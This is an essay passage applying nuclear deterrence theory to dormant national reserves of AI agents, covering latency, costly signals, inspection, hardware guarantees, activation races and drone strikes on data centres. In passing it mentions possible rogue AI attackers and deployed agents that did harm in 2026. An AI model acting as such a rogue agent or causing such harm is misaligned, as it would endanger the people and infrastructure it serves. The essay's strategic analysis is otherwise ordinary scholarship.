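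The other reading is that Iran's latency failed to deter attack because it came without restraint, as the theory predicts. Two months before the June strikes, Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, warned that some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was determined to build the bomb. He wrote that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for an attack. But he thought Iran could still use deterrence by delayed attack or by doubt, and that it might be easier than it seemed to convince attackers that its programme would survive a first strike. The article therefore did not clearly predict that deterrence would fail.

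The secret research contributed to Israel's decision to attack, which supports the second reading. But Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained only if the country's leaders have decided to build the bomb, made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and have no intention of turning back. American officials said in 2024 that the research did not show that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, so by Fuhrmann's definition Iran was probably still restrained. The theory explains the strikes only if restraint depends on what the attacker believes, which a government can't be sure of before it is attacked.

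Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to use latent deterrence. Nobody has attacked them, but all three are American allies, so it is hard to tell whether latency helped prevent an attack. Iran had relied on Hezbollah and its own missiles to protect its nuclear plants, and the major attack came after Israel had weakened both.

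Iran may still build a bomb, and the Soufan Center's *Unraveling the Regime?* (2025) argued that the June strikes had probably strengthened Iran's incentive to do so. Building one would carry out the threat Iran made in 2024, but too late to prevent the strikes.

### What "activate if attacked" would threaten

No one has tested Fuhrmann's mechanisms on AI, so what follows is reasoning by analogy. When asked about AI and cyberattacks, Fuhrmann said there was little data. The analogy is also imperfect because the nuclear mechanisms work mainly by punishment, whereas defensive agents are meant to work mainly by denial.

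In the AI version of deterrence by proliferation, a state would threaten to field agents if a rival attacked or fielded its own. This might influence a rival that regularly spies on the state's networks, since agents guarding them would make spying harder. The threat is easy to believe because activating agents costs far less than building a nuclear arsenal, and the state can switch them off again. But the rival may expect the state to activate them eventually whatever the rival does, which would weaken the threat. The United States could hardly make it convincingly after pledging in March 2026 to adopt agentic AI rapidly.

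With delayed attack, the owner would threaten to send agents against the attacker's banks or power stations. A ten-day delay would barely weaken such a threat, and copies of the agents stored in several places would be harder to destroy than a centrifuge plant. But a state with missiles and sanctions can already retaliate, so the threat would help smaller countries most. It would also require agents trained to attack, the kind rivals have most reason to fear.

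Deterrence by doubt is the mechanism that best suits denial. An intruder can't easily tell whether an agent is already watching a network, and the defender doesn't need to know who the intruder is. The difficulty is that many cyberattacks are cheap. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000, the prize is $10 million, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected gain is $1 million. If the attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agent is on guard, and that it would stop 80 percent of attempts, the chance of success falls to

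10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 6%

The expected gain is still $600,000, sixty times the cost. It would be $200,000 even if the attacker were certain that an agent was on guard. Agents on guard would therefore stop many attacks without deterring people from trying. Agents in storage would not stop attacks that finished before the agents were activated. An owner that encouraged doubt about whether agents were on guard would also undermine its claim to be holding them back.

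Punishment could change the attacker's calculation, but only if the victim can identify the attacker:

P(punishment) = P(identified) × P(victim responds, if identified)

Suppose the punishment would cost the attacker $10 million and the victim would respond half the time it identified the attacker. If the chance of identification is 30 percent, the expected punishment is $1.5 million, which exceeds the original expected gain of $1 million. At 5 percent, the expected punishment is only $250,000, and the attack is worthwhile. Anthropic could investigate the Chinese operation in 2025 because the attackers were using its model, but attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no usage records with a supplier.

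The effect of a threat to activate would therefore depend heavily on the attacker. These are rough judgements:

| Attacker | Effect of threatened punishment | Effect of threatened activation for defence |
|---|---|---|
| State planning a campaign of several months | Some, if the victim can identify it | Some, because agents might remove the intruders before they finish |
| State planning one fast strike | Some, if the victim can identify it | Little, because it expects to finish first |
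| Criminal group | Little, if it is hard to find or arrest | Little, because a failed attempt costs it almost nothing |
| Rogue AI | Unknown, since it may have nothing its victim can threaten | Unknown, though it might hide or act sooner |

Fuhrmann sees a similar limit in the nuclear case. If an invader could topple a government quickly, latency would help only a country within days of having a bomb.

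The threat is most likely to deter a patient state that expects its victim to identify it as the attacker. Even that state would have to know that the reserve exists and believe that it would work, and a government that keeps its AI agents sealed away gives rivals little evidence of either.

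## Making a reserve believable without alarming rivals

To deter attacks, the owner of a reserve has to convince rivals that it can activate its agents. It also has to convince them that it won't do so unless somebody attacks, which is Fuhrmann's condition of restraint. The best evidence of ability, such as a finished agent and chips ready to run it, makes the promise of restraint harder to believe.

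### How a stronger threat weakens the promise

The political scientist Tristan Volpe found the same problem in nuclear diplomacy. In 1975 American intelligence observed that several allies had used the prospect of building a bomb to press Washington for concessions, offering nuclear restraint in return. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted more military help and firmer defence commitments, and Japan wanted Okinawa back.

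Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, argues that every technical step towards a bomb makes a country's offer to stop harder to believe. A country without nuclear plants has little to threaten with. A country close to a weapon can threaten easily, but it must do a great deal to show that it would stop, partly because mature nuclear programmes are hard to reverse. The best bargaining position is a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, which a country enters when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

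Volpe studied demands for concessions, mostly from the United States, rather than attempts to deter an attack. But both require a threat combined with a promise, so the dilemma should apply to deterrence too.

The zone may be much narrower for AI, because a tool model can become a rough agent within days. By contrast, a country that has just learned to enrich uranium must still do a lot of work to build an arsenal, which gives others time to notice a broken promise.

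Without alarming rivals, a state can show them more of the slow part of activation, which is preparing agents to defend particular networks. Agreements with power companies, trained operators and regular drills would show that the state could defend itself, but would be of little use for attacking others.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A state planning aggression would make the same reassuring promises as a peaceful one, so rivals look for promises that impose some loss on the state making them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which distinguishes costly signals by when the sender bears the loss and whether its later behaviour changes the size of that loss. The examples here apply the classification to a reserve.

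| Signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A government publicly promises not to activate agents unless attacked, and would lose votes and allies if it did |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | It builds an office for foreign inspectors beside its data centre |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | It pays to run that office every year |
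| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | It deposits money with a neutral country, which keeps the money if the promise is broken |

Patell and Guest test these signals in a simple game. State A is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A sends a signal that lowers its payoff by m, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would lower each side's payoff by c. If B doesn't attack, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive A would gain V from doing so.

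When A ties its hands or pays a reducible cost, an aggressive A compares these payoffs:

Exploit: V − m

Hold back: 0

It holds back only if m is at least as large as V. With a sunk or instalment cost, the comparison is

Exploit: V − m

Hold back: −m

The cost is the same on both sides, so it doesn't affect the choice. It doesn't reveal A's intentions either, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding the war and would pay at least as much to look harmless. The cost of the inspectors' office shouldn't reassure anyone by itself, though the inspectors' findings might still be useful.

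### Restraint by a state with overwhelming power

Patell and Guest, who are not writing about a reserve, ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. They call such a threat "trampling". A rival that feared trampling might attack before the United States gained that power.

They identify two problems that make any signal less convincing. The power-shift problem is that the signal has to work in a future where the sender is far stronger. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made very rich, and foreign disapproval matters less to a state that nobody can punish. The type-shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones. In the game, B refrains from war only if

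p ≤ c ÷ L

where p is the chance that a restrained A later turns aggressive and L is B's loss from being trampled. If trampling would be 20 times as bad for B as a preventive war, B would attack if it put that chance above 5 percent.

A "foreclosure guarantee" would avoid both problems by making trampling impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them even when their operators asked. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would struggle to check the systems they knew about, and would also need to rule out secret ones. An AI system's ordinary research could produce a weapon that worked without the AI. A limited system might also help build a successor without the limits.

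Patell and Guest suggest combining several near-term measures, each probably inadequate by itself. Diplomats could repeat and explain the promise. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave, and the government could audit any removal of those rules. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could give Congress more access to secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, and declare that it would use those weapons only in response to aggression.

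They would also strengthen Congress's role in decisions to use force, but the wording matters. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An AI first strike could fall outside that definition, since it might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The rules on covert action also have gaps, since a president can sometimes limit notice to eight members of Congress. Even well-designed rules could backfire by suggesting that the government expects to have new AI weapons soon.

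The paper's conclusion depends on what rivals believe. If they are sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage and wants to trample them, reassuring them would take major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest think rivals are more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and how the country would behave. In that case, modest measures might reassure them enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other strategies.

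### What carries over to a state that abstains

A state that keeps its agents in storage needs less trust from its rivals than one that deploys them. It has not acquired overwhelming power, so it probably has less to gain by breaking its promise, and a smaller penalty could be enough to deter it. The type-shift problem remains serious, however, because a reserve may outlast many governments, and a later one could turn aggressive. If the chance of such a turn were 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18 percent.

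A foreclosure guarantee that ruled out activation altogether would defeat the purpose of a reserve. The owner would want to rule out attack while keeping defence, and Patell and Guest's three most speculative measures differ greatly in how well they would do that:

- Escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. This suits a reserve badly, because its owner would need the chips during an attack, when the connection might fail. A cash deposit would avoid that problem, but it might be too small to matter.
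- Active shields. These are weapons with built-in limits that allow only defensive use. A weapon that has to recognise an attack is hard to design, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to deceive it. A geographical limit is simpler. The equivalent for an agent would be permission to act only on its owner's networks, which suits a reserve well. But the owner might remove the limit, and an agent that can find flaws in its own country's software can probably find them in a rival's.
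- Automatic degradation. A mechanism would lock or destroy important assets if the state struck first, perhaps by cutting power to its military data centres. The 2015 Iran deal had a loose precedent in sanctions that returned unless the UN Security Council voted otherwise. For a reserve this could be disastrous, because a rival that faked the trigger could disable the defending agents just before attacking.

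### Revealing and concealing

Proving that an agent works can also make it less useful. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that a new tank still works after the enemy has learned about it, but some capabilities depend on secrecy. In the 1960s the United States hid how well it could track Soviet missile submarines because it feared the Soviets would make them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. But rivals aren't deterred by a capability they don't know about, and they tend to disbelieve claims made without proof.

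They advise considering whether the capability is unique and how easily a rival could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly developed CANOPY WING, a programme to interfere with Soviet military command systems, and kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted their air-defence communications. That ability was not unique, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets. Green and Long similarly find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it may be possible to duplicate it and if they doubt that the rival can respond.

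By this test, the owner of a defensive agent should reveal very little. An attacker that has watched the agent can rewrite its own software and practise against an imitation of the agent. The attacker might also use records of the agent's actions to train another model, as Ai2 did with its teacher model.

One compromise is to reveal what a capability can do but hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020) recommends the same approach for weapons in *Article Review 145*. Anthropic did something similar when it announced the flaws that Mythos Preview had found but kept the model's weights private.

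This helps a state prove its ability, but deception would make its promise of restraint less believable. If a government is known to have lied about how its weapons work, rivals are unlikely to believe that its agents are switched off.

Too much secrecy can be dangerous as well. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI affect stability even when those beliefs are wrong. A state that hid its reserve completely might therefore cause more alarm than one that showed a modest agent.

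### What inspectors could check

Outside inspection would be better evidence of restraint than a government's own word. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Volpe and Jane Vaynman place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible plants with few uses, whereas military and civilian AI often work the same way and are spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would need such close access to tell them apart that they would also see military and commercial secrets.

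Rockets show how much it helps to be able to tell a technology's different uses apart. In the 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed when the Soviets refused inspections. By the early 1970s, many missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits without on-site inspections.

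Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI systems recognisable. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce standards for this, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. The owner of a reserve could apply the idea by running its agents only on marked chips in a separate building. Rivals could then watch the building, but they couldn't rule out a copy running on ordinary chips elsewhere.

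Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that a more realistic start would be confidence-building measures, which make activities more open without limiting them.

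A reserve's owner might want to prove four things:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What a rival still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are present | A count of the chips, and the site's power supply | Whether there are more elsewhere |
| The chips are idle | Electricity use and activity logs | How soon the owner could start using them |
| A training run has not taken place | Chip logs and network traffic | Whether the owner split the run between sites or copied a finished model |
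| Nobody has run the stored weights | Seals on the storage device and logs from nearby chips | Whether another copy exists |

Idle chips are the easiest kind of reserve for inspectors to understand, but also the most expensive to keep. The owner could offset the cost by renting them out, but inspectors would then have to work out what the tenants were running.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computing. A large run is fairly easy to detect because it needs many chips, a lot of power and coordination. But the amount of computing is an imperfect guide to capability, since better methods need less of it and a model can gain abilities by computing for longer when it answers. Inspectors who discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model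 have "information, not a warning". A stored agent has already been trained, so monitoring training runs would reveal only whether its owner was training a replacement.

Inspectors would also learn how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were. Daley counts this as a drawback. A state with a reserve might partly welcome it, because it wants rivals to know that it can mobilise. But an attacker could use the same details to choose which data centre to hit first.

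Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rivals with more doubts, and critics of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. In talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Even with better instruments, each government would still have had to decide how much doubt to accept.

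### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Some researchers hope to get this evidence from the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a processor in a secure enclosure that could produce verifiable claims about an AI chip's past use and future behaviour. In principle, these claims could show that a chip had never run the sealed agent, while keeping private what else it had run. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take "several years" to develop.

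Rivals would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a chip could contain a similar weakness. Two blocs might design the processor together, or each might supply its own processor and have the device lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. Inspectors would then oversee the factories, keep a registry of chips and test random samples.

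Suppose they closely examined one device in 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, the chance of examining at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 percent

The check would have only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single altered device. Other checks might still catch it, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. The thief or the owner could then run the model on ordinary chips.

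They accept that small amounts of computing power would stay outside the system, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. That is more convincing for training a model than for running one, because 200 unregistered chips could run 1,000 agents if each chip could run five, the round figure used earlier.

The guarantees would therefore provide strong evidence about the chips that carried them, but they would not cover other chips or copies, or show what the owner intended. A government might accept the rules for years and then break open the enclosures in a crisis. Rivals might notice, but perhaps not in time to respond.

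### An observed exercise

A state could build a replica of its electricity grid's computer network and invite a rival's observers to watch an agent defend it. The observers might choose 20 attacks, of which the agent stops 17. Engineers would then encrypt the file containing the agent's weights and publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would change if the file did. They would lock the storage device in a vault, under seals that the observers would check every year.

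| Question | What the rival learns | What it still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work? | It stopped 17 of 20 attacks on a replica | How well it would defend the real grid |
| Is the same agent in the vault? | The stored file matches the published fingerprint | Whether that file ran in the exercise, unless it trusts the hardware |
| Is the agent dormant? | Nobody has broken the seals | Whether another copy is running |
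| Is it only for defence? | It defended the network in this exercise | Whether a different scaffold would let it attack |
| How fast could the state activate it? | How long the staff took to start it on the replica | How long testing, connection and permission would take in a crisis |
| Will the state wait for an attack? | The present government accepted observers | What a later government would do |

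The score would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent, even if the 20 attacks were a fair sample. They probably would not be, because the observers would keep their best attacks secret. The agent might therefore score lower against the rival's real attacks, and the rival would know this.

The state must also decide how much to show the observers. Full records of the agent's actions would help the rival practise against it. If the state showed only the score, the rival might suspect that the staff knew the attacks in advance. Letting the observers choose the attacks on the day would address that suspicion without revealing how the agent works.

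The exercise is much better evidence of ability than of restraint. It might discourage a rival planning a long campaign against the grid. But a rival that feared attack would learn that a working agent existed and would have only the state's word that there was no second copy.

The evidence would also go out of date as attackers' models and the grid's software changed. An intact seal would prove only that the old agent was still there, so the state would have to repeat the exercise, perhaps with a new agent.

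## The pressure to activate first in a crisis

A state that invites a rival to watch its agents may find that the rival has a reserve too. Each reserve might then discourage the other side from activating its own, because a lead that lasts only a few days is worth little. But in a crisis, each side might also fear being left behind. Nuclear strategists have argued about this problem since 1946.

### Factories that deter factories

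The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for controlling nuclear energy, proposed putting the world's dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have stopped a country's army from seizing the plants on its territory, so the planners wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. As Ford explains, a government that seized its plants would know that others could seize theirs, so it could not expect to keep a monopoly.

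In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn argued that a "mobilization base", the industry that lets a country rearm quickly, makes it safer to sign an arms treaty, because the country can respond if the other side cheats. But he also thought complete disarmament would be fragile. Ten hidden weapons would hardly matter between two countries that have thousands each, but they could be decisive if nobody else had any.

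Jonathan Schell was more hopeful in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that because nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, a country that rearmed would soon face rearmed rivals. As he put it, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Michael Mazarr's 1997 proposal for virtual arsenals relied on the same reasoning. Both insisted that the means of rearming had to survive an attack, since otherwise the first country to rearm could stop the others from following.

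### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling thought this was where the idea broke down. His argument against a world without nuclear weapons has five steps:

1. Every responsible government would keep the means to rebuild its weapons, because it would assume that the others were doing so.
2. When a major war looked likely, each would expect its rivals to start rebuilding, and would hurry to do the same.
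3. The first to finish a few weapons would have a brief monopoly. It could bomb its rivals' laboratories and stores, try to kill their leaders, or demand that they surrender and admit inspectors.
4. Governments would prepare for this in peacetime, with mobilisation plans on a hair trigger, regular drills, and lists of the other side's facilities to strike.
5. Any crisis could therefore start a race to rearm, and any war could become nuclear.

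Governments could rush to activate first without any of them being an aggressor, because each would believe it was acting in self-defence. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on winning early victories before Russia's larger army had finished mobilising. Once one power mobilised, the others felt they had to do the same.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that potential weapons deter at all, arguing that only "the products of factories" can. He expected countries to worry constantly that rivals could rearm faster, and to compete to shorten their own rearmament times. He also worried that an aggressor might seize a city before its victim could rearm, then bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war to get it back. The AI reserve that takes ten days to activate has the same weakness against a theft that takes six hours.

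Ford adds an objection that he thinks the debate has neglected. Potential weapons discourage a rival from rearming only if the rival wants an advantage over other nuclear powers. A country that fears a neighbour's tanks might want the bomb even if everybody else then built one. Similarly, a competitor's ability to activate its own agents will not deter a company that activates agents to make money.

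### Is the urge to strike first irresistible?

Mazarr replied that states were highly unlikely to adopt plans to launch weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford sees little basis for this confidence. A country losing a war, or with one chance to stop a rival from rearming, might ignore its stated plans.

Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought a rearmament race would be less dangerous after its first stage, because the first weapons on alert would act as "ballast". Ford points out that this undermines Blair's own case for taking weapons off alert. If a few ready weapons calm a crisis, taking every weapon off alert may be a mistake.

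Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, questions how useful a brief nuclear monopoly would be. He draws on Ward Wilson's argument that wars end when armies are beaten, not when cities are destroyed, and a handful of bombs is poorly suited to beating armies. He argues that governments that had agreed to disarm would have accepted this and arranged a quick conventional response to cheating. They would still have plans to rearm, but they would weigh the drawbacks before using them.

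Müller (2017), in *Icon off the mark*, objects that Schelling's scenario removes the weapons but leaves the rest of today's world unchanged. Governments that still thought war likely would never give up their last hundred weapons, so the major powers would have to settle their worst disputes before disarming. Müller also doubts that a rearmament programme could stay hidden. It would need guards around the material and experts who practised their work, and inspectors would be looking for both.

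Müller's argument is convincing about nuclear disarmament, but it doesn't apply well to AI. Rivals could hold AI reserves without trusting each other, because neither had deployed its agents yet. Their engineers' practice would also look much like ordinary software work. Bollfrass's argument applies better, because a short lead in deploying agents may gain a side very little, depending on how much damage its agents can do before the other side's are running.

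### The activation game

A simple game shows how much the pressure to activate first depends on the value of a lead. Two states each have a reserve, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hold it back or activate it. The invented figures below are the first state's payoffs, and the second state's are the mirror image.

| | Rival holds | Rival activates |
|---|---|---|
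| **Hold** | 3 | 0 |
| **Activate** | 2 | 1 |

Both states do best if neither activates its AI agents. A state that activates alone does less well, because it takes on the risks of running agents and gains only a modest lead. A state does worst if it holds back while the other activates.

If p is the probability that the rival holds, the expected payoffs are

Hold: 3p

Activate: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

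Holding is worth 3p and activating is worth 1 + p, where p is the probability that the other side holds, so holding is better when p is above 1/2. If a lead becomes more valuable and the payoff for activating alone rises from 2 to 2.8, activating is worth 1 + 1.8p, and holding is better only when p is above 5/6.

A state that is 80 percent sure its rival will hold would itself hold in the first case and activate in the second. It would still prefer that both held, and it may be no more aggressive than before. The rival can work this out too, and would then have a reason to activate first, which would give each state more reason to fear the other.

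Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use similar tables for the decision to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task. They describe supporters of racing as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. They argue that racing is more dangerous than this implies and that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for racing together to 1.

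With those numbers, holding back is as good as racing only if the rival is certain to hold back too, so any doubt favours racing. But they warn against reading much into the exact numbers and put more weight on the claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In the game, restraint raises p, provided the rival can see it.

### Activation that nobody can see

Restraint in deploying autonomous AI is hard to see, because chips can switch from running a tool to running an agent without any visible change. If engineers had already tested the agent and connected it to the networks, activation might take only hours.

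Schelling recalled that Cold War strategists wanted crisis preparations to be invisible, so that they did not alarm the enemy, but also so visible that the enemy could tell when nobody was making them. Activating AI agents invisibly achieves the first aim, which has some value. According to Blair, the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its nuclear forces in several crises without American intelligence noticing, so the United States had nothing to react to. But if activation is invisible, a state that is holding its agents back during a crisis has no quick way to prove it to its rival.

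Fast activation can reduce or increase the pressure to go first, depending on whether both sides have it. If both can activate within an hour, the slower one is exposed for an hour at most, and neither has to act on the first rumour. But if one side needs an hour and the other ten days, the slower side has good reason to start early. Mazarr saw the same danger in nuclear rearmament and wanted to ensure that no state could gain enormous leverage by rearming faster than the others.

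The game is also less dangerous if agents can only defend. An agent that only guards its owner's power stations takes nothing from a dormant rival, so the rival would lose little by waiting. But the rival can't easily confirm that a defensive agent will stay defensive.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the further steps as cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on chips and power supplies. Since every state would expect sabotage, none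 would try to reach superintelligence first.

Critics doubt that this kind of deterrence would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves further study because it might allow more time for safety work, but they expect any deterrence to be temporary, since better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also fear escalation. If AI projects became very secure against hackers and spies, governments could stop them only with missiles, and one might strike a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a dangerous system.

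Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to add measures that make the threat stable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

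MAIM works better against training than against activation. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, which gives a rival time to notice it, issue a warning and plan an operation. Activation might be over in hours, so a rival that waited for proof would be too late. It would have to strike on suspicion or plant malicious software in advance. Planting software in advance closely resembles the fourth step of Schelling's argument, in which every power keeps a list of its rivals' facilities and stands ready to hit them.

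### Data centres as targets

Until 2026, physical attacks on data centres were mostly theoretical. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, disrupting banks, payments and delivery apps across the region. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

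The damage lasted into September, when Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that the sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American-designed chips Russia will struggle to replace. Days later, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Ukrainian telecom company's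 data centre, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

These sites were easy targets because data centres are large, fixed in place, mostly above ground and hard to hide. It was much harder to know what was running inside them. Iranian media said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site to find out how it supported the American military. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work. A state trying to destroy a rival's reserve would face the same uncertainty, so it might hit every large data centre it could reach.

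None of these attacks is known to have been meant to stop an AI system, so they don't test MAIM directly. But they do show that shared vulnerability doesn't guarantee restraint, since Russia and Ukraine each hit the other's data centres even though their own were vulnerable.

### Making a reserve hard to destroy

A national reserve could fit into a single building. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 agents would need 20,000 chips. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling (a round figure), the reserve would need 30 megawatts. The data centre near Kaluga that Ukrainian drones hit in October is rated at 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

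Spreading the chips out would help a great deal. Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of disabling any one site. An owner with all its chips in one place has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. If the chips are spread evenly over ten sites, and the outcome at each site is independent, the chance of losing more than half of them is about 5 percent. Copies of the agent's weights are even easier to spread out, though each additional copy must be guarded against theft.

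Schelling warned about a "perverse" kind of dispersal, in which a weapon's parts are kept in different places and the enemy can disable it by destroying any one of them. If an AI reserve needs its chips, its control centre and its link to the electricity grid, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all three survive is 0.7³, or 34 percent. Each site should therefore be able to work without the others.

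Owners could also build their data centres underground. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed this for nuclear reserves, arguing that modern tunnelling would let states bury their facilities deep enough to make a successful first strike much less likely. Ford answers that a state would have to protect the whole system, including transport and communications, not just separate pieces in separate caverns. The UAE was considering underground data centres by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A buried data centre would still need electricity and cooling from the surface.

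In the game, a reserve that survives attack raises the payoff for being caught dormant. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.8, and activating alone still pays 2.8, the states compare

Hold: 3p + 0.8 × (1 − p)

Activate: 2.8p + 1 × (1 − p)

Holding is then better if p is at least 1/2, down from 5/6. A tougher reserve would probably also make activating alone less valuable, because a first strike would achieve less, and that would lower the threshold further.

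### Compared with agents that are already running

If rivals keep their agents running all the time, they don't need to race to activate them, and neither side can catch the other with its agents dormant. A few secret extra agents would also matter less, as Kahn observed about hidden bombs. But running agents can do harm on an ordinary day, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026. Keeping agents in reserve concentrates more of the danger in crises, when officials are frightened and most tempted to skip the tests.

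The yearly danger from a race between reserves can be written as

Serious crises per year × P(both rush to activate) × P(disaster, if they rush)

If a serious crisis occurs once every five years, each crisis has a 50 percent chance of causing a rush to activate, and each rush has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, the yearly risk of disaster is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Reserves would then be the safer choice if running agents all the time carried a yearly risk of more than 1 percent. Nobody knows either risk. But even if Schelling's objection is right about crises, reserves could still be safer overall, because the objection leaves out the risk of running agents between crises.

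Rivals could also combine the two by each keeping a small number of well-tested defensive agents running and holding the rest in reserve. This would be Blair's ballast, since a state with some agents already running has less to fear from activating the others late. But the rivals would no longer be abstaining completely, and they would need to monitor the running agents.

Schelling also mentioned a hurried "rearmament agreement" in which both sides would build small arsenals under the inspections they already used for disarmament. With AI, rivals in a crisis might agree to activate a fixed number of defensive agents on the same day. They would have to negotiate the terms beforehand, because a deal that took a week to reach would come too late if either side could activate in an afternoon.

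## How algorithmic progress and open-weight models erode a reserve

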